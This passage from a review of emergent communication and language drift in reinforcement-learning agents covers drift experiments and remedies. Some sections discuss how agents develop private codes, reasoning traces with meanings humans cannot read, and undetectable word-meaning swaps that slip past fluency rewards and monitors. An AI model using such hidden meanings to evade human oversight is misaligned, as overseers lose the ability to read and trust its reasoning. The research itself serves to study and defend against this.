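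Both limits matter, because an answerer with four symbols and a memory could still use a table like the one above, while one with twelve symbols and no memory could have several words for red and choose among them by shape. Kottur and colleagues changed both limits at once, so their results don't show how much each contributed in practice. Even the compositional code failed on about a quarter of the new cases. In those failures, the questioner usually asked the right questions, but the answerer gave a wrong value for the unfamiliar object, such as the wrong colour.

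In the signalling game counts, only a tiny minority of the codes that earned full reward were compositional. The results from the first two settings are consistent with that. The third setting produced a compositional code by ruling out nearly every other code.

Other researchers have used iterated learning, in which new agents learn from a sample of an earlier generation's messages and have to fill in the rest. A compositional code survives this better because a learner can work out messages it has never seen. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) reports that neural networks trained this way developed highly compositional codes, which also worked better on new objects. Summing up such results, *Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* (2020) notes that agents can handle new cases without a compositional code, though they do better with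 one, and that training reaches less systematic codes more easily.

### Signalling without listening

In the picture game, success proves that the messages matter, since the receiver has no other way to identify the target. That inference fails when agents can also act on what they see for themselves. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, therefore distinguished two things. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it sees or does. Positive listening means that the messages change what another agent does. (Ryan Lowe is the researcher whom The Register had quoted on the Facebook agents.)

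Their agents played simple games in which two players choose actions at the same moment and a table gives the payoffs. Both players saw the table, which changed every round, and each sent a symbol before acting. One agent seemed to learn to announce its next action. A measure called speaker consistency captures this:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / ( p(a) p(m) ) ]

Here p(a, m) is how often action a and message m occur together, and p(a) and p(m) are how often each occurs overall. The sum is zero if messages and actions are unrelated. If there were two equally common actions and the messages always revealed which one the agent took, the sum would be log 2, or about 0.69. The agents scored 0.20, well above the score for random messages.

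Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The original messages still predicted the sender's actions just as well, with a score of 0.20. The other agent never received them, so they couldn't have developed to inform it. The correlation arose because the same internal layers produced both the action and the message. When the researchers used a separate network to produce the messages, the score fell to 0.03.

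To measure listening, they used the same formula but set the messages by hand. They gave the listener each possible message in the same game and recorded how its action probabilities changed. The message made practically no difference in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight, because each agent could already predict the other's action from the payoff table.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, also discusses this causal test and repeats the warning that a receiver may ignore an informative message. The simple version of the test measures only a message's effect on the next action, so it can miss effects that appear several steps later.

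Lowe and colleagues also warn against testing messages by just removing them from trained agents and seeing whether the agents do worse. Networks often fail on unfamiliar input, so the agents may do worse with an empty message even if their usual messages carried nothing. For the Facebook agents, swapping in repeated words from another dialogue would therefore be a better test than deleting the repeated words. A reasoning trace could also predict a model's answer without helping to produce it.

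### Translating "neuralese"

Even when messages influence a partner, people may want to know what the messages mean. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied agents that sent each other lists of 64 numbers instead of symbols, an artificial language the paper called "neuralese". Ordinary machine translation learns from texts available in both languages, and there are none for neuralese and English.

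They proposed that two messages mean the same thing if they give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. For a message z, let β(z) be the probability of each situation the speaker might be in, given that it sent z and given what the listener can see. The quality of a translation from z to z′ is then:

q(z, z′) = E[ KL( β(z) ‖ β(z′) ) ]

This is the KL divergence between the two sets of beliefs, averaged over the contexts in which the speaker might use the messages. The translator chooses the English phrase with the lowest divergence. To estimate the beliefs, it needs records of agents playing with each other and of people playing with each other, but the two sets of games don't have to match.

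The alternative would be to choose the phrase that leads the listener to the right action. Andreas and colleagues use an example about shapes to explain why they rejected this. A speaker's language has a separate word for each of three shapes, while the listener's language has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. If the speaker means a large hexagon, the accurate translation is "many", but that word also covers a small shape, so the listener may pull the wrong lever. "Few" is false, but guarantees the right lever because it covers only a large shape. A translator trained to produce the right action would therefore give a false description. Andreas and colleagues wanted people to form true beliefs about the agents, so they chose the accurate translation.

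They proved a limit on how much reward this choice can lose in simple one-message games. If q is at most D and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a listener who acts sensibly on the translation loses at most √(2D) in average reward. With D = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2.

The method did better than the alternatives on games about colours and pictures of birds, but it did poorly on a driving game in which two cars that couldn't see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. The researchers tested whether a listener could tell from a message which of two situations the speaker was in. Agents were right 85% of the time with each other's messages, and a simulated human listener was right 77% of the time with human messages. When neuralese was translated into English, the simulated listener was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a random translation. The dictionary also contained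 only phrases people had used while playing, so it had no good translation for a message about a distinction people never drew.

### How long the messages are

*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the codes agents invent are efficient in message length. Human languages tend to give frequent words short forms, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. The researchers trained a speaker and a listener on 1,000 meanings, with the most common appearing 1,000 times as often as the rarest. The speaker could use up to 30 symbols per message, and the reward did not depend on length.

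The agents learned to communicate almost perfectly, but their code was the opposite of what Zipf's law describes. Nearly all their messages were long, and the most frequent meanings had the longest messages. The table gives average message lengths for an alphabet of 40 symbols, with frequent meanings weighted more heavily.

| Code | Average length in symbols |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |
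| The 1,000 most common English words | 3.7 |
| Agents with a penalty on length | 7.2 |
| Random typing, no two messages alike | 21.3 |
| Agents without a penalty | 29.4 |

The preference for long messages seems to come from the listener. Before training, speakers favored long messages no more than random typing would. But when Chaabouni and colleagues gave various codes to untrained listeners, the trained speakers' long messages produced the most distinct internal states, which made them easier to tell apart. The speakers also faced no penalty for length. People have shown the same preference in laboratory games where longer messages took no extra effort.

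Adding a penalty of 0.5 per symbol to the error the agents had to minimise led the agents to use shorter messages for frequent meanings, as in human languages. A message of 30 symbols now added 15 to the total, and one of seven added 3.5. But training took longer and failed more often, and with a heavy enough penalty the agents never learned to communicate.

So rewarding agents only for success does not make their codes short. The agents in this experiment were small recurrent networks, though, and Chaabouni and colleagues left other designs for later work.

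The long messages were full of repetition. One began 3, 1, 3, 3, followed by seven 1s and five 4s. This looks a lot like "to me to me to me" in the Facebook dialogue, where length was also unpenalized. The repetitive messages identified their meanings almost perfectly, so repetition alone doesn't prove that a message is empty, but this doesn't settle whether the Facebook dialogue was a code.

### Shared codes and the cost of a readable one

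Recent work has studied when invented codes come to resemble human language in other ways. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) placed two agents on a five-by-five grid with two items. Each agent could see the value of only one item, and both had to pick up the more valuable one at the same moment. They could send one of four symbols at each step. Each agent had its own network and learned only from its own experience.

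Two agents that had trained only with each other succeeded 98.7% of the time. When the researchers paired an agent with a copy of itself, the success rate fell to 6.5%, because each agent had learned to send one code and understand another. People can normally understand the sentences they produce, a property linguists call interchangeability, but agents don't need it to earn reward with one fixed partner.

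Either of two changes fixed this. When agents sometimes played with copies of themselves during training, they succeeded 96.8% of the time both with their partner and with a copy. When a third agent joined the group, success with a copy rose to 94.4% without any self-play, because a common code is simpler than a separate one for each partner. The agents also sent more similar messages in the same situation. In a ring of 15 agents with self-play, where each trained only with its two neighbours, success fell gradually with distance around the ring, somewhat like mutual understanding between dialects.

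Larger groups also tended to have more compositional codes. The researchers measured this by checking whether similar situations got similar messages. The score levelled off at about six agents without self-play and at 12 to 15 with it. Pairs with self-play scored highest, but Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues suspect they had simply fitted their code to one partner.

The researchers describe their agents' codes as having five hallmarks of human language. By the standard of Lowe and colleagues, the messages mattered. In a test where both items had high values, so that neither agent could guess from its own view, agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time and agents trained without them 40%. But the codes were not readable. To recover the items' positions and values from the messages, the researchers had to train a classifier on 3,500 examples, and it was right only some of the time. A model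 that reads its own reasoning trace is in a similar position to an agent in self-play. It has to be able to use what it writes, but other readers may not be able to understand it.

Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, claims that agents are much less efficient when they have to use a human-readable code. Two agents on a five-by-five grid had to stand on a treasure at the same time. Pairs that developed their own code needed 28.7 steps on average, while pairs with a fixed code designed by a person needed 43.2, or 50.5% more. Zhang takes this as a sign that a language-like format doesn't suit the agents' internal processing.

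The experiment is weak evidence for that. Each agent could see its own position and the treasure, and no treasure was more than eight moves away. Two agents could have ignored every message, walked to the treasure and waited, finishing in eight steps or fewer. Both groups were far slower, so the comparison mostly shows how badly each had learned the task after 500 attempts. The experiment also had no comparison group without messages. The paper at one point describes the difference as 50.5% fewer steps, when the correct figure is about 34%, and it reports that the invented code carried 2.6 bits per symbol, when a four-symbol code can carry at most 2.

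The older experiments had mixed results. In Task and Talk, the readable code still earned full reward in training and did much better on new objects. Teaching the picture-game sender 100 ordinary names did not reduce its success either. But the length penalty in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments made training slower and less reliable. In the 2020 comparison by Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, the speaker with an invented code did better with its trained listener than the speaker that imitated human captions. Using English doesn't fully explain that gap, because the imitating speaker also had no reward training to teach it which details would help.

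## How agents that start from English lose its meanings

The Facebook agents, like today's language models, learned from human text before they learned from reward, but too little of their dialogue is available to show whether their words had changed meaning. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game in which two agents start with English and a researcher can check every message against what it should have meant.

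### Translating through English

The first agent gets a French sentence and writes an English one. The second agent sees only the English and writes German. The reward depends on the German alone, so the agents get the same reward for a garbled English message as for a perfect one if the German is correct.

Both agents were small networks that had learned to translate using subtitled TED talks. They then played the game on 30,000 pictures with captions in French, English and German. Lee and colleagues left the English captions out of the game and kept them for checking the messages.

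The second agent learned by supervised training to produce the correct German from whatever message it received. The first agent learned by policy gradient, with this reward:

R = log p_B(German | message)

Here p_B is the probability that the second agent assigns to the correct German caption. The reward is 0 when p_B is 1 and becomes more negative as p_B falls. Both agents keep learning, so they can adapt to each other.

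At first the English messages became extremely long, because the first agent had no incentive to stop and tended to repeat one word, much like the Facebook agents. Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of the French sentence, because the extra words alone would have lowered the English score.

That score is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a human translation. A falling English score indicates drift, and the German score reflects how well the agents did their task.

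| What the agents learned from | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| TED talks only | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Game, but only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Game, both learn from the task | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task and pictures | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Task and fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Task, fluency and pictures | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When both agents learned from the task alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. Most of the German gain didn't depend on the English changing, since the second agent gained 6 of those 8 points by itself when the English was fixed. It seems to have done this mostly by getting used to captions after training on talks. The agents that stayed closer to English also produced better German than the ones that drifted freely. So at least in this game, the agents didn't need to drift from English to do the task well, though the reward allowed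 it.

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues reran the game with a different training method that passes corrections from the second agent back through the message to the first. The German score rose by 11.3 points and the English score fell by 10.2, so the drift also happens without the policy gradient. Capping the message length reduced the fall in the English score to 6.0 points.

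### Rewarding fluency

The obvious remedy is to pay the first agent for writing good English as well. Lee and colleagues added a second term to its reward:

R = log p_B(German | message) + β log p_LM(message)

Here p_LM is the probability of the message under a separate language model trained on ordinary English, and β sets how much fluency counts. For the results in the table above, that model was trained on Wikipedia articles. The picture remedy adds a similar term for how well the message matches the picture that the caption described, as scored by a model trained to pair pictures with captions.

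The fluency term recovered 9 of the 15 lost points, and language models trained on picture captions recovered up to 13. That looks like a success, but BLEU gives credit for "the" and full stops as well as for "child" and "black". Lee and colleagues therefore also checked which kinds of word survived. When the human translation of a TED talk contained a given kind of word, the agents produced the same word this often:

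| Kind of word | Task only | With fluency | With fluency and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Full stop | 36% | 84% | 88% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 26% | 25% | 29% |

The fluency reward more than doubled the figures for "to" and full stops. Nouns and verbs, which carry most of a caption's meaning, gained one point each, and adjectives lost eleven. So the reward repaired the form of the messages, but much of their meaning was still lost. The test counts even good synonyms as misses, but that applies to all three columns.

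The BLEU scores support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Adding pictures to the fluency reward raised the English score by about 2 points with the Wikipedia model and by a little over 1 with the others. Scores varied by about as much between runs, although the difference was significant in a test on paired sentences. The agents trained for fluency alone wrote slightly more probable English than those that also had pictures, but their messages were further from the correct translations.

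Adding pictures without the fluency term barely improved the English score. A model that matches messages to pictures can probably recognise a scene from relevant words in any order, so it does little to keep the messages grammatical.

### Which words the agents kept

Agents trained on the task alone used the most common English words much less often, which flattened the distribution of words. Lee and colleagues suggest that these words do little to distinguish one sentence from another. The agents used a slightly larger vocabulary than the human captions did, 3,197 different words compared with 3,046. But each message contained on average only 9.2 different words, compared with 11.9 in a human caption, and the rest of the words in the message were repeats.

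For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" five more times. The second agent translated this into a German sentence meaning "an older man in a black shirt looks at the table". Lu and colleagues take "teaching" to mean "man" here. They may be right, but the second agent could also have guessed "man", because that word often follows "old" in captions.

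With the fluency reward, the vocabulary instead shrank to 2,438 words, and the agents overused common ones. Their captions also contained many quotation marks, which are normally rare in captions but common in the text that language models learn from.

The formula explains why the agent tended to drop adjectives. Every extra word lowers the probability of a message, and an unusual word lowers it more. Suppose that after "a man in a", the language model gives "jacket" a probability of 1 in 50 and "black" 1 in 100, and that after "black" it gives "jacket" 1 in 10. Before multiplying by β, the penalty for "jacket" is log 50, or about 3.9, and the penalty for "black jacket" is log 1,000, or about 6.9. Leaving out "black" therefore reduces the penalty by 3.0 times β, and the sentence is still good English. The agent gains from keeping "black" only if the word helps the second agent by more than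 that. With the fluency reward, the agent's actual message about the old man was "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", and the German left out the colour too. When pictures also counted towards the reward, the message included "black" again.

One pair of agents trained on the task alone used "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human translation had "child", though nothing in the training data linked the two words. The pair turned "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" into correct German for a child sitting on a rock. "Punk" is better evidence of a new meaning than "teaching", because the substitution happened repeatedly.

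Such a change could start with a lucky guess, as codes do in Lewis's signalling game. The training encourages the first agent to try some unlikely words. If it writes "punk" for a child, the second agent becomes slightly more likely to read the word that way, and "punk" earns a higher reward the next time. Few captions need the word for an actual punk, so there is little to correct the new meaning. Lee and colleagues didn't trace the change step by step. They report that such substitutions still occurred, but less often, with the fluency reward, and that they saw none once pictures were added.

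### When two colours change places

"Punk" appeared in messages that were already broken English, so a reader would have been suspicious anyway. An invented example shows how meaning could change with no visible damage. Suppose the captions describe girls in coats, half of them red and half blue, and that during training the agents have swapped the two colour words:

| French caption says | English message | German caption says |
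|---|---|---|
| red coat | "The girl wears a blue coat." | red coat |
| blue coat | "The girl wears a red coat." | blue coat |

The German is right every time, so the task reward is at its maximum. The English sentences are the same two as before and occur equally often, so the average fluency reward hasn't changed.

If red and blue coats are not equally common, swapping the two words changes the fluency reward slightly. Suppose 60% of the coats are red, and the language model gives "red" a probability of 3% and "blue" 2%. The swap then lowers the average log probability by 0.2 × log 1.5, or about 0.08, much less than the 3.0 the agent could gain by dropping an adjective. A comparison with human translations would reveal the swap, but five of the six words in each sentence would still match.

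If the agents swapped "red" and "blue", their message would call a red coat blue, and comparing it with the picture would reveal the error. The picture reward can therefore protect meanings that the fluency reward can't. It wouldn't help if the agents swapped "Tuesday" and "Thursday", because a picture doesn't usually show the day of the week.

Agents may not make this swap often. If only one of them changes the colour words, the German comes out wrong, just as a lone player loses by abandoning a convention in Lewis's signalling game. Words like "red" are also so common that an isolated change in their meaning would lower the reward. Still, the example shows that neither reward would undo the swap once both agents had made it.

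Lu and colleagues used a much simpler game in which they could check every word. Each object had five properties, and each value of a property had one correct word. The agents started at about 65% accuracy. Training on the task improved both the sender's words and the receiver's answers. The answers ended up more accurate than the words, so the receiver was identifying some properties correctly from wrong words.

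### People as listeners

A reference translation can show that a message has changed, but not whether a person would still understand it. Lazaridou and colleagues tested human understanding directly in the 2020 picture game that the three kinds of drift come from. They used cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, and collected 400 answers from people for each speaker.

Besides its probability measure of structural drift, the paper measures semantic drift automatically, using a language model that also receives the target picture and counts of the words and three-word phrases a message shares with human captions of that picture. These measures can show that a caption doesn't fit its picture, but they don't take the other picture into account, so they can't show whether the caption would help anyone choose between the two.

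All the speakers learned from human captions, and most also learned from reward, but the methods combined the two differently. In fine-tuning, reward training came after caption training and could change the whole speaker. In joint training, the speaker learned from captions and reward at the same time. In reranking, the researchers froze the captioning network after caption training. This network drafted 20 captions, and reward trained only a separate part of the speaker that chose which draft to send.

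The table gives results for pairs of similar pictures. In the last column, a more negative number means less ordinary English.

| Speaker | Trained partner correct | People correct | Log probability of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Fine-tuned on reward | 82% | 62% | −442.0 |
| Fine-tuned, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Joint training, captions given little weight | 94% | 71% | −18.1 |
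| Joint training, captions given equal weight | 90% | 69% | −10.7 |
| Reranking by a score learned from reward | 92% | 81% | −10.2 |
| Reranking with a model of the listener | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

Fine-tuning on reward alone made the speaker worse for people than no reward training. One of its messages began "it is camping camping" and continued in the same way.

The two joint-training rows are a second case in which fluency and meaning did not go together. Giving the captions more weight made the messages much more like ordinary English, but people did no better with them. With 400 answers per speaker, the drop from 71% to 69% could easily be chance, but we would expect an improvement if fluency had been the problem.

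Reranking caused the least drift. The best version scored each draft by multiplying its own estimate of the probability that a listener would pick the target after reading the draft by the probability the captioning network gave the draft. People found the target 86% of the time with these captions, and 87% of the time with human captions that a program had chosen because they shared few words with captions of the other picture.

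Lazaridou and colleagues acknowledge that reranking limits the speaker to sentences the captioning network drafts. With a more general language model, there might be no suitable draft among the 20. Reranking also doesn't fully protect meanings, even though the reward changes only which sentences get sent and leaves the captioning network unchanged. The version that used only the learned score sent "the tent is in the tree" for a tent on the ground, and the researchers found that it sometimes used "tree" to mean ground.

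### A true sentence with a private meaning

Lazaridou and colleagues then restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and, assuming the captions were accurate, true.

When reward training changed only the part that chose captions, the trained listener was right 88% of the time and people were right 92% of the time. When training could also change how the speaker processed pictures, the listener's accuracy rose to 92% and people's fell to 90%. When it could change how both agents processed pictures, the listener's rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The more of the two agents training could change, the more they relied on something that people couldn't get from the captions.

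In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was the target, but the listener picked the right one. The researchers suggest that the sentence might have come to mean that the hat was yellow, or that the target picture was darker. They didn't find out which, and a single correct pick could also be luck. The pattern across the three versions is stronger evidence of pragmatic drift than this example.

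Like the Facebook researchers, Lazaridou and colleagues tried freezing the partner. They trained a listener on well-chosen human captions, froze it and used it to reward new speakers. People's success rose from 69% to 75% with the fine-tuned speaker that had a KL penalty, and from 81% to 86% with the simpler reranker. It rose by only one point with the better reranker, and fell from 71% to 68% with joint training. The frozen listener was right 80% of the time with the jointly trained speaker, so that speaker had probably learned phrases that worked on the listener but not on people, as the Facebook agent may have done with "Deal".

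Messages can move away from human text and still be useful. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) rewarded a larger captioning model, based on GPT-2, when a frozen picture-search model could use its caption to find the right picture among 100. For pictures and captions gathered from the web, the search model's success rose from 82.5% to 94.4%, while the captions' score on a standard measure of similarity to the human ones fell from 87 to 55. People also picked out pictures better with the new captions than with the human ones.

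The problem here was the human captions, which came from text attached to web pictures. One read "digital art selected for the #", where the trained model wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". A lower similarity score would count as drift from that dataset, but the model's caption is plainer English and describes more of the picture. Drift measures therefore depend on which human text they use as the standard.

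A speaker's reward can also depend on more than the listener's final choice. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), speakers built on vision-language models learned from estimates of where a listener would look while interpreting a description. They produced much better descriptions than speakers rewarded only for whether the listener found the target.

### Small models and known meanings

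The agents of 2019 and 2020 were much worse at English than current language models are. Each translator in the game of Lee and colleagues was a recurrent network with a single layer of 256 units. The speakers of Lazaridou and colleagues had 512 units and a vocabulary of 2,685 words, and wrote captions of at most 25 words. Unsurprisingly, reward could easily push such models away from English, so the size of their drift is weak evidence of how far a large model would move. The finding that fluency doesn't guarantee meaning is more robust, because it doesn't depend on model size. In the colour example, the fluency reward would miss the swap no matter how good the language model behind it was.

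Each short message had a known correct meaning, given by a French sentence or a picture, so the researchers could find "punk" by looking up what the word should have been. Nobody has such a reference for the reasoning a model writes on the way to an answer. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) therefore had to measure drift indirectly in the reasoning traces of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They showed other models part of a trace, without the question, and tested whether those models could guess the answer it led to. This test can reveal a trace that has become hard to follow, but it could easily miss a word that has changed its meaning, because a reader may be able to guess the answer from the numbers alone.

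## Training methods that keep agents close to human language

Freezing one of the Facebook agents kept the pair from drifting away from human language together, but a frozen agent can't improve at its own part of the task. A reward for matching pictures protected some meanings in the translation game, though most tasks don't come with pictures. Several other methods avoid at least one of these drawbacks.

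### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues adapted iterated learning, the generation-by-generation training that other researchers had used to make invented codes more compositional. Their version starts from agents that already know English. In the game where two agents translate French into German through English, it repeats this cycle:

1. Copy both agents. The copies are the teachers and the originals are the students.
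2. Train the two teachers together on the task for 4,000 steps. Nothing rewards good English, so they begin to drift.
3. Have the English-writing teacher translate French captions, always choosing its most probable next word. Train the English-writing student to reproduce these translations for 200 steps.
4. Hold that student fixed and train the German-writing student on the task for 300 steps, so that it gets used to the new messages.
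5. Discard the teachers, copy the students and start again.

Imitation filters out drift partly because it lasts only 200 steps. In that time, the student mostly learns patterns that recur throughout the teacher's messages, such as a better vocabulary for captions, and misses oddities that occur in only a few contexts.

Using only the teacher's most probable words filters the messages further. Suppose the teacher has begun to write "punk" for a child 30% of the time and still writes "child" 70% of the time. The student is trained only on "child", so the next teacher starts without the new habit. If the teacher wrote "punk" 60% of the time, the student would be trained only on "punk". The teacher's training must therefore stop before its new words become the most probable ones. In a simpler game, Lu and colleagues found that a moderate length of teacher training worked best. When it was too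 short, imitation kept interrupting the learning, and when it was too long, the teacher had drifted before the student imitated it.

The student also has to start out knowing English. Earlier mathematical work had shown that when each learner in a chain starts blank, the language ends up reflecting the learners' biases, whatever the first generation spoke. Lu and colleagues tried resetting the student to the original English model every cycle, but the task score soon stopped rising, so they carried over the student from the previous cycle instead.

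The table compares this method with others in the translation game, showing each method's results when its German score was highest. "Human translations" means the agents also kept training on the translated TED talks they had first learned from.

| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Game, but only the second agent learns | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| Game, both learn from the task | 14.5 | 27.1 |
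| Task and human translations, weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| Task and human translations, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Task and human translations, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |

Without protection against drift, the English score in this table falls by about 15 points, more than the 10.2 that Lu and colleagues report in their text. With seeded iterated learning, the English score didn't fall, and the German score was the highest of any method. But it was only about one point higher than the German score with human translations at a weight of 1.

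Two further results support the filtering explanation. After most imitation phases, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training, the English score dropped sharply each time, so the method limits drift only while it runs.

Meaning improved less than fluency. A program that used the English caption to pick the right picture from 20 succeeded 21.9% of the time before the game, 21.7% after seeded iterated learning, and 9.7% after unprotected training. The agents still failed on rare words. For a man cooking burgers on a black grill, the student wrote "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue". Imitation would probably not undo a consistent swap of "red" and "blue", since the student learns whatever the teacher does regularly.

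### Adding human text to the teacher

In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), the same team ran the translation game for longer. Agents trained on the task and human translations together kept their English for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly lost it. Giving the human translations more weight only delayed the collapse, and it lowered the German score. Agents trained with seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but they gave lower probabilities to the captions people had written.

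The collapse may have come from a conflict between the two kinds of training. The human translations were of talks, while the game used picture captions. Early in training, the adjustments that would improve the task score were on average unrelated to those that would improve the fit to human text, but the two sets of adjustments began to point in opposite directions when the English score collapsed. Lu and colleagues say they don't know exactly how this would cause drift.

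Their variant trains the teacher on both the task and human translations, while the student still only imitates the teacher, so the student never receives two conflicting sets of adjustments. The variant achieved the highest English score of the methods they compared, with a similar German score and no collapse. Its agents also fitted human captions better than agents from the original method, though not as well as agents trained on human translations throughout. Mixing human translations into the student's training instead was unstable. The variant again requires a stock of human text and adds another weight to tune.

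### A listener with several tasks

People keep using the same words for very different purposes, which may help to hold the words' meanings in place. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, tested whether this also works for agents. (Lewis is Mike Lewis, from the Facebook study.)

They began with a signalling game in which a speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The listener then pushes a button. A triangle calls for the red button and a square for the blue one. Let s be the probability that the speaker sends the correct phrase, and l the probability that the listener takes a phrase literally. The average reward is:

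J = ½ · s · l + ½ · (1 − s)(1 − l)

The pair succeeds if the speaker is correct and the listener literal, or if both reverse the phrases. Training changes s, how often the speaker is correct, at a rate of l − ½, and l, how often the listener is literal, at a rate of s − ½. If l starts at 0.7 and s at 0.2, s initially rises at a rate of 0.2 while l falls at a rate of 0.3. l drops below ½ before s can rise above it, and both then move towards the reversed code. Jacob and colleagues proved that the meanings reverse whenever s + l starts below 1.

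Jacob and colleagues then added a second speaker with the opposite task, in which a triangle calls for the blue button. Both speakers share one listener and start with the same habits, sending "push blue" 80% of the time when they see a triangle. This message is a mistake for the first speaker and pulls the listener towards reading "blue" as red, but it is correct for the second and pulls the listener equally hard towards the literal meaning. These effects cancel out, so the listener stays at 0.7 while both speakers adapt to it. Their messages become more literal, and then the listener does too. Jacob and colleagues proved that with two such speakers, a listener that starts above one half always ends up fully literal.

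The proof covers only agents with one adjustable number each, and the cancellation depends on the speakers having opposite tasks. Two speakers with the same task would pull the listener in the same direction.

The experiment used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and attack each other. One agent, the instructor, chose from 500 common human instructions, such as "attack with dragon", and another, the executor, controlled the units. Both first learned to imitate people from 76,045 instructions paired with the actions that followed, and then learned from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 otherwise. In the multitask version, one executor worked with three instructors, each playing under different rules about which units beat which.

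The table shows the share of games won. The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because their executors trained on the same total number of games.

| Executor's instructor | One set of rules | One set of rules, three times the games | Three sets of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one it trained with, original rules | 65.7% | 86.9% | 76.5% |
| One that only imitated people, original rules | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
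| Unfamiliar, new rules D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Unfamiliar, new rules E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Unfamiliar, new rules F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

With the same amount of practice, the specialised executor won about ten points more with its own instructor. The multitask executor won slightly more every time the instructor was unfamiliar. Multitasking therefore made the executor somewhat less skilled under the original rules but somewhat better at following other instructors.

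Jacob and colleagues also checked meanings directly by giving the executors random instructions to build a particular unit and recording what they built. The probabilities of building a wrong unit, summed over all kinds of unit, came to 2.98 for the executor with one set of rules and 1.98 for the multitask executor, so much of the drift remained. The meaning of "swordman" shifted the most, towards "spearman". The researchers suggest this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger under the original rules, so an executor that misread the word tended to win more often. Different rules can remove that advantage.

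### Separating strategy from wording

A more direct method is to stop reward from changing how the agent words its messages. "Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues" (He et al., 2018) divides a negotiation agent into three parts. A parser uses handwritten rules to reduce each incoming message to a rough label, such as "propose, $150". A manager chooses a label for the reply. A generator then finds a sentence that a person used for the same purpose in a similar context and fills in the new price. Only the manager learns from reward, and it chooses among fewer than ten kinds of label, so reward can't damage the grammar.

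He and colleagues tried this on Facebook's game and on a new game in which people bargain over goods advertised on Craigslist, a classified-ads site. When they rewarded agents for their own gains, the agents that learned to choose words scored 1.7 out of 5 for human-like behaviour in both games, and those that learned to choose labels scored 2.8. In the Craigslist game, three sentences made up 81.6% of everything the word-choosing agent wrote.

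Protecting the wording didn't stop the label-choosing agent from learning an unreasonable strategy. It learned to insist on its offer, and the share of its Craigslist negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 84% before reward training to 22% after it. Training could also change how the agent used ordinary English sentences. When He and colleagues rewarded long conversations, the agent used questions to keep the conversation going. Questions made up 42.4% of its messages as a buyer, compared with 30.2% for other agents. The method also limits the agent to moves that the designers have labeled, and labeling moves is easier in a bargaining game than in open-ended reasoning.

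### What a KL penalty can and can't stop

Language-model training more often uses the KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what happens without it. The best policy puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward, even if the reward is a perfect measure of quality. With the penalty, training maximises:

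E[ r(x) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x) is the reward for text x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. At the best solution, r(x) − β log[ π(x) / π₀(x) ] is the same for every text, because otherwise the model could gain by moving probability from one text to another. Solving for π gives:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It disappears when we compare two texts, so the odds between them depend only on their starting odds and the difference in reward, Δr:

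final odds = starting odds × exp( Δr / β )

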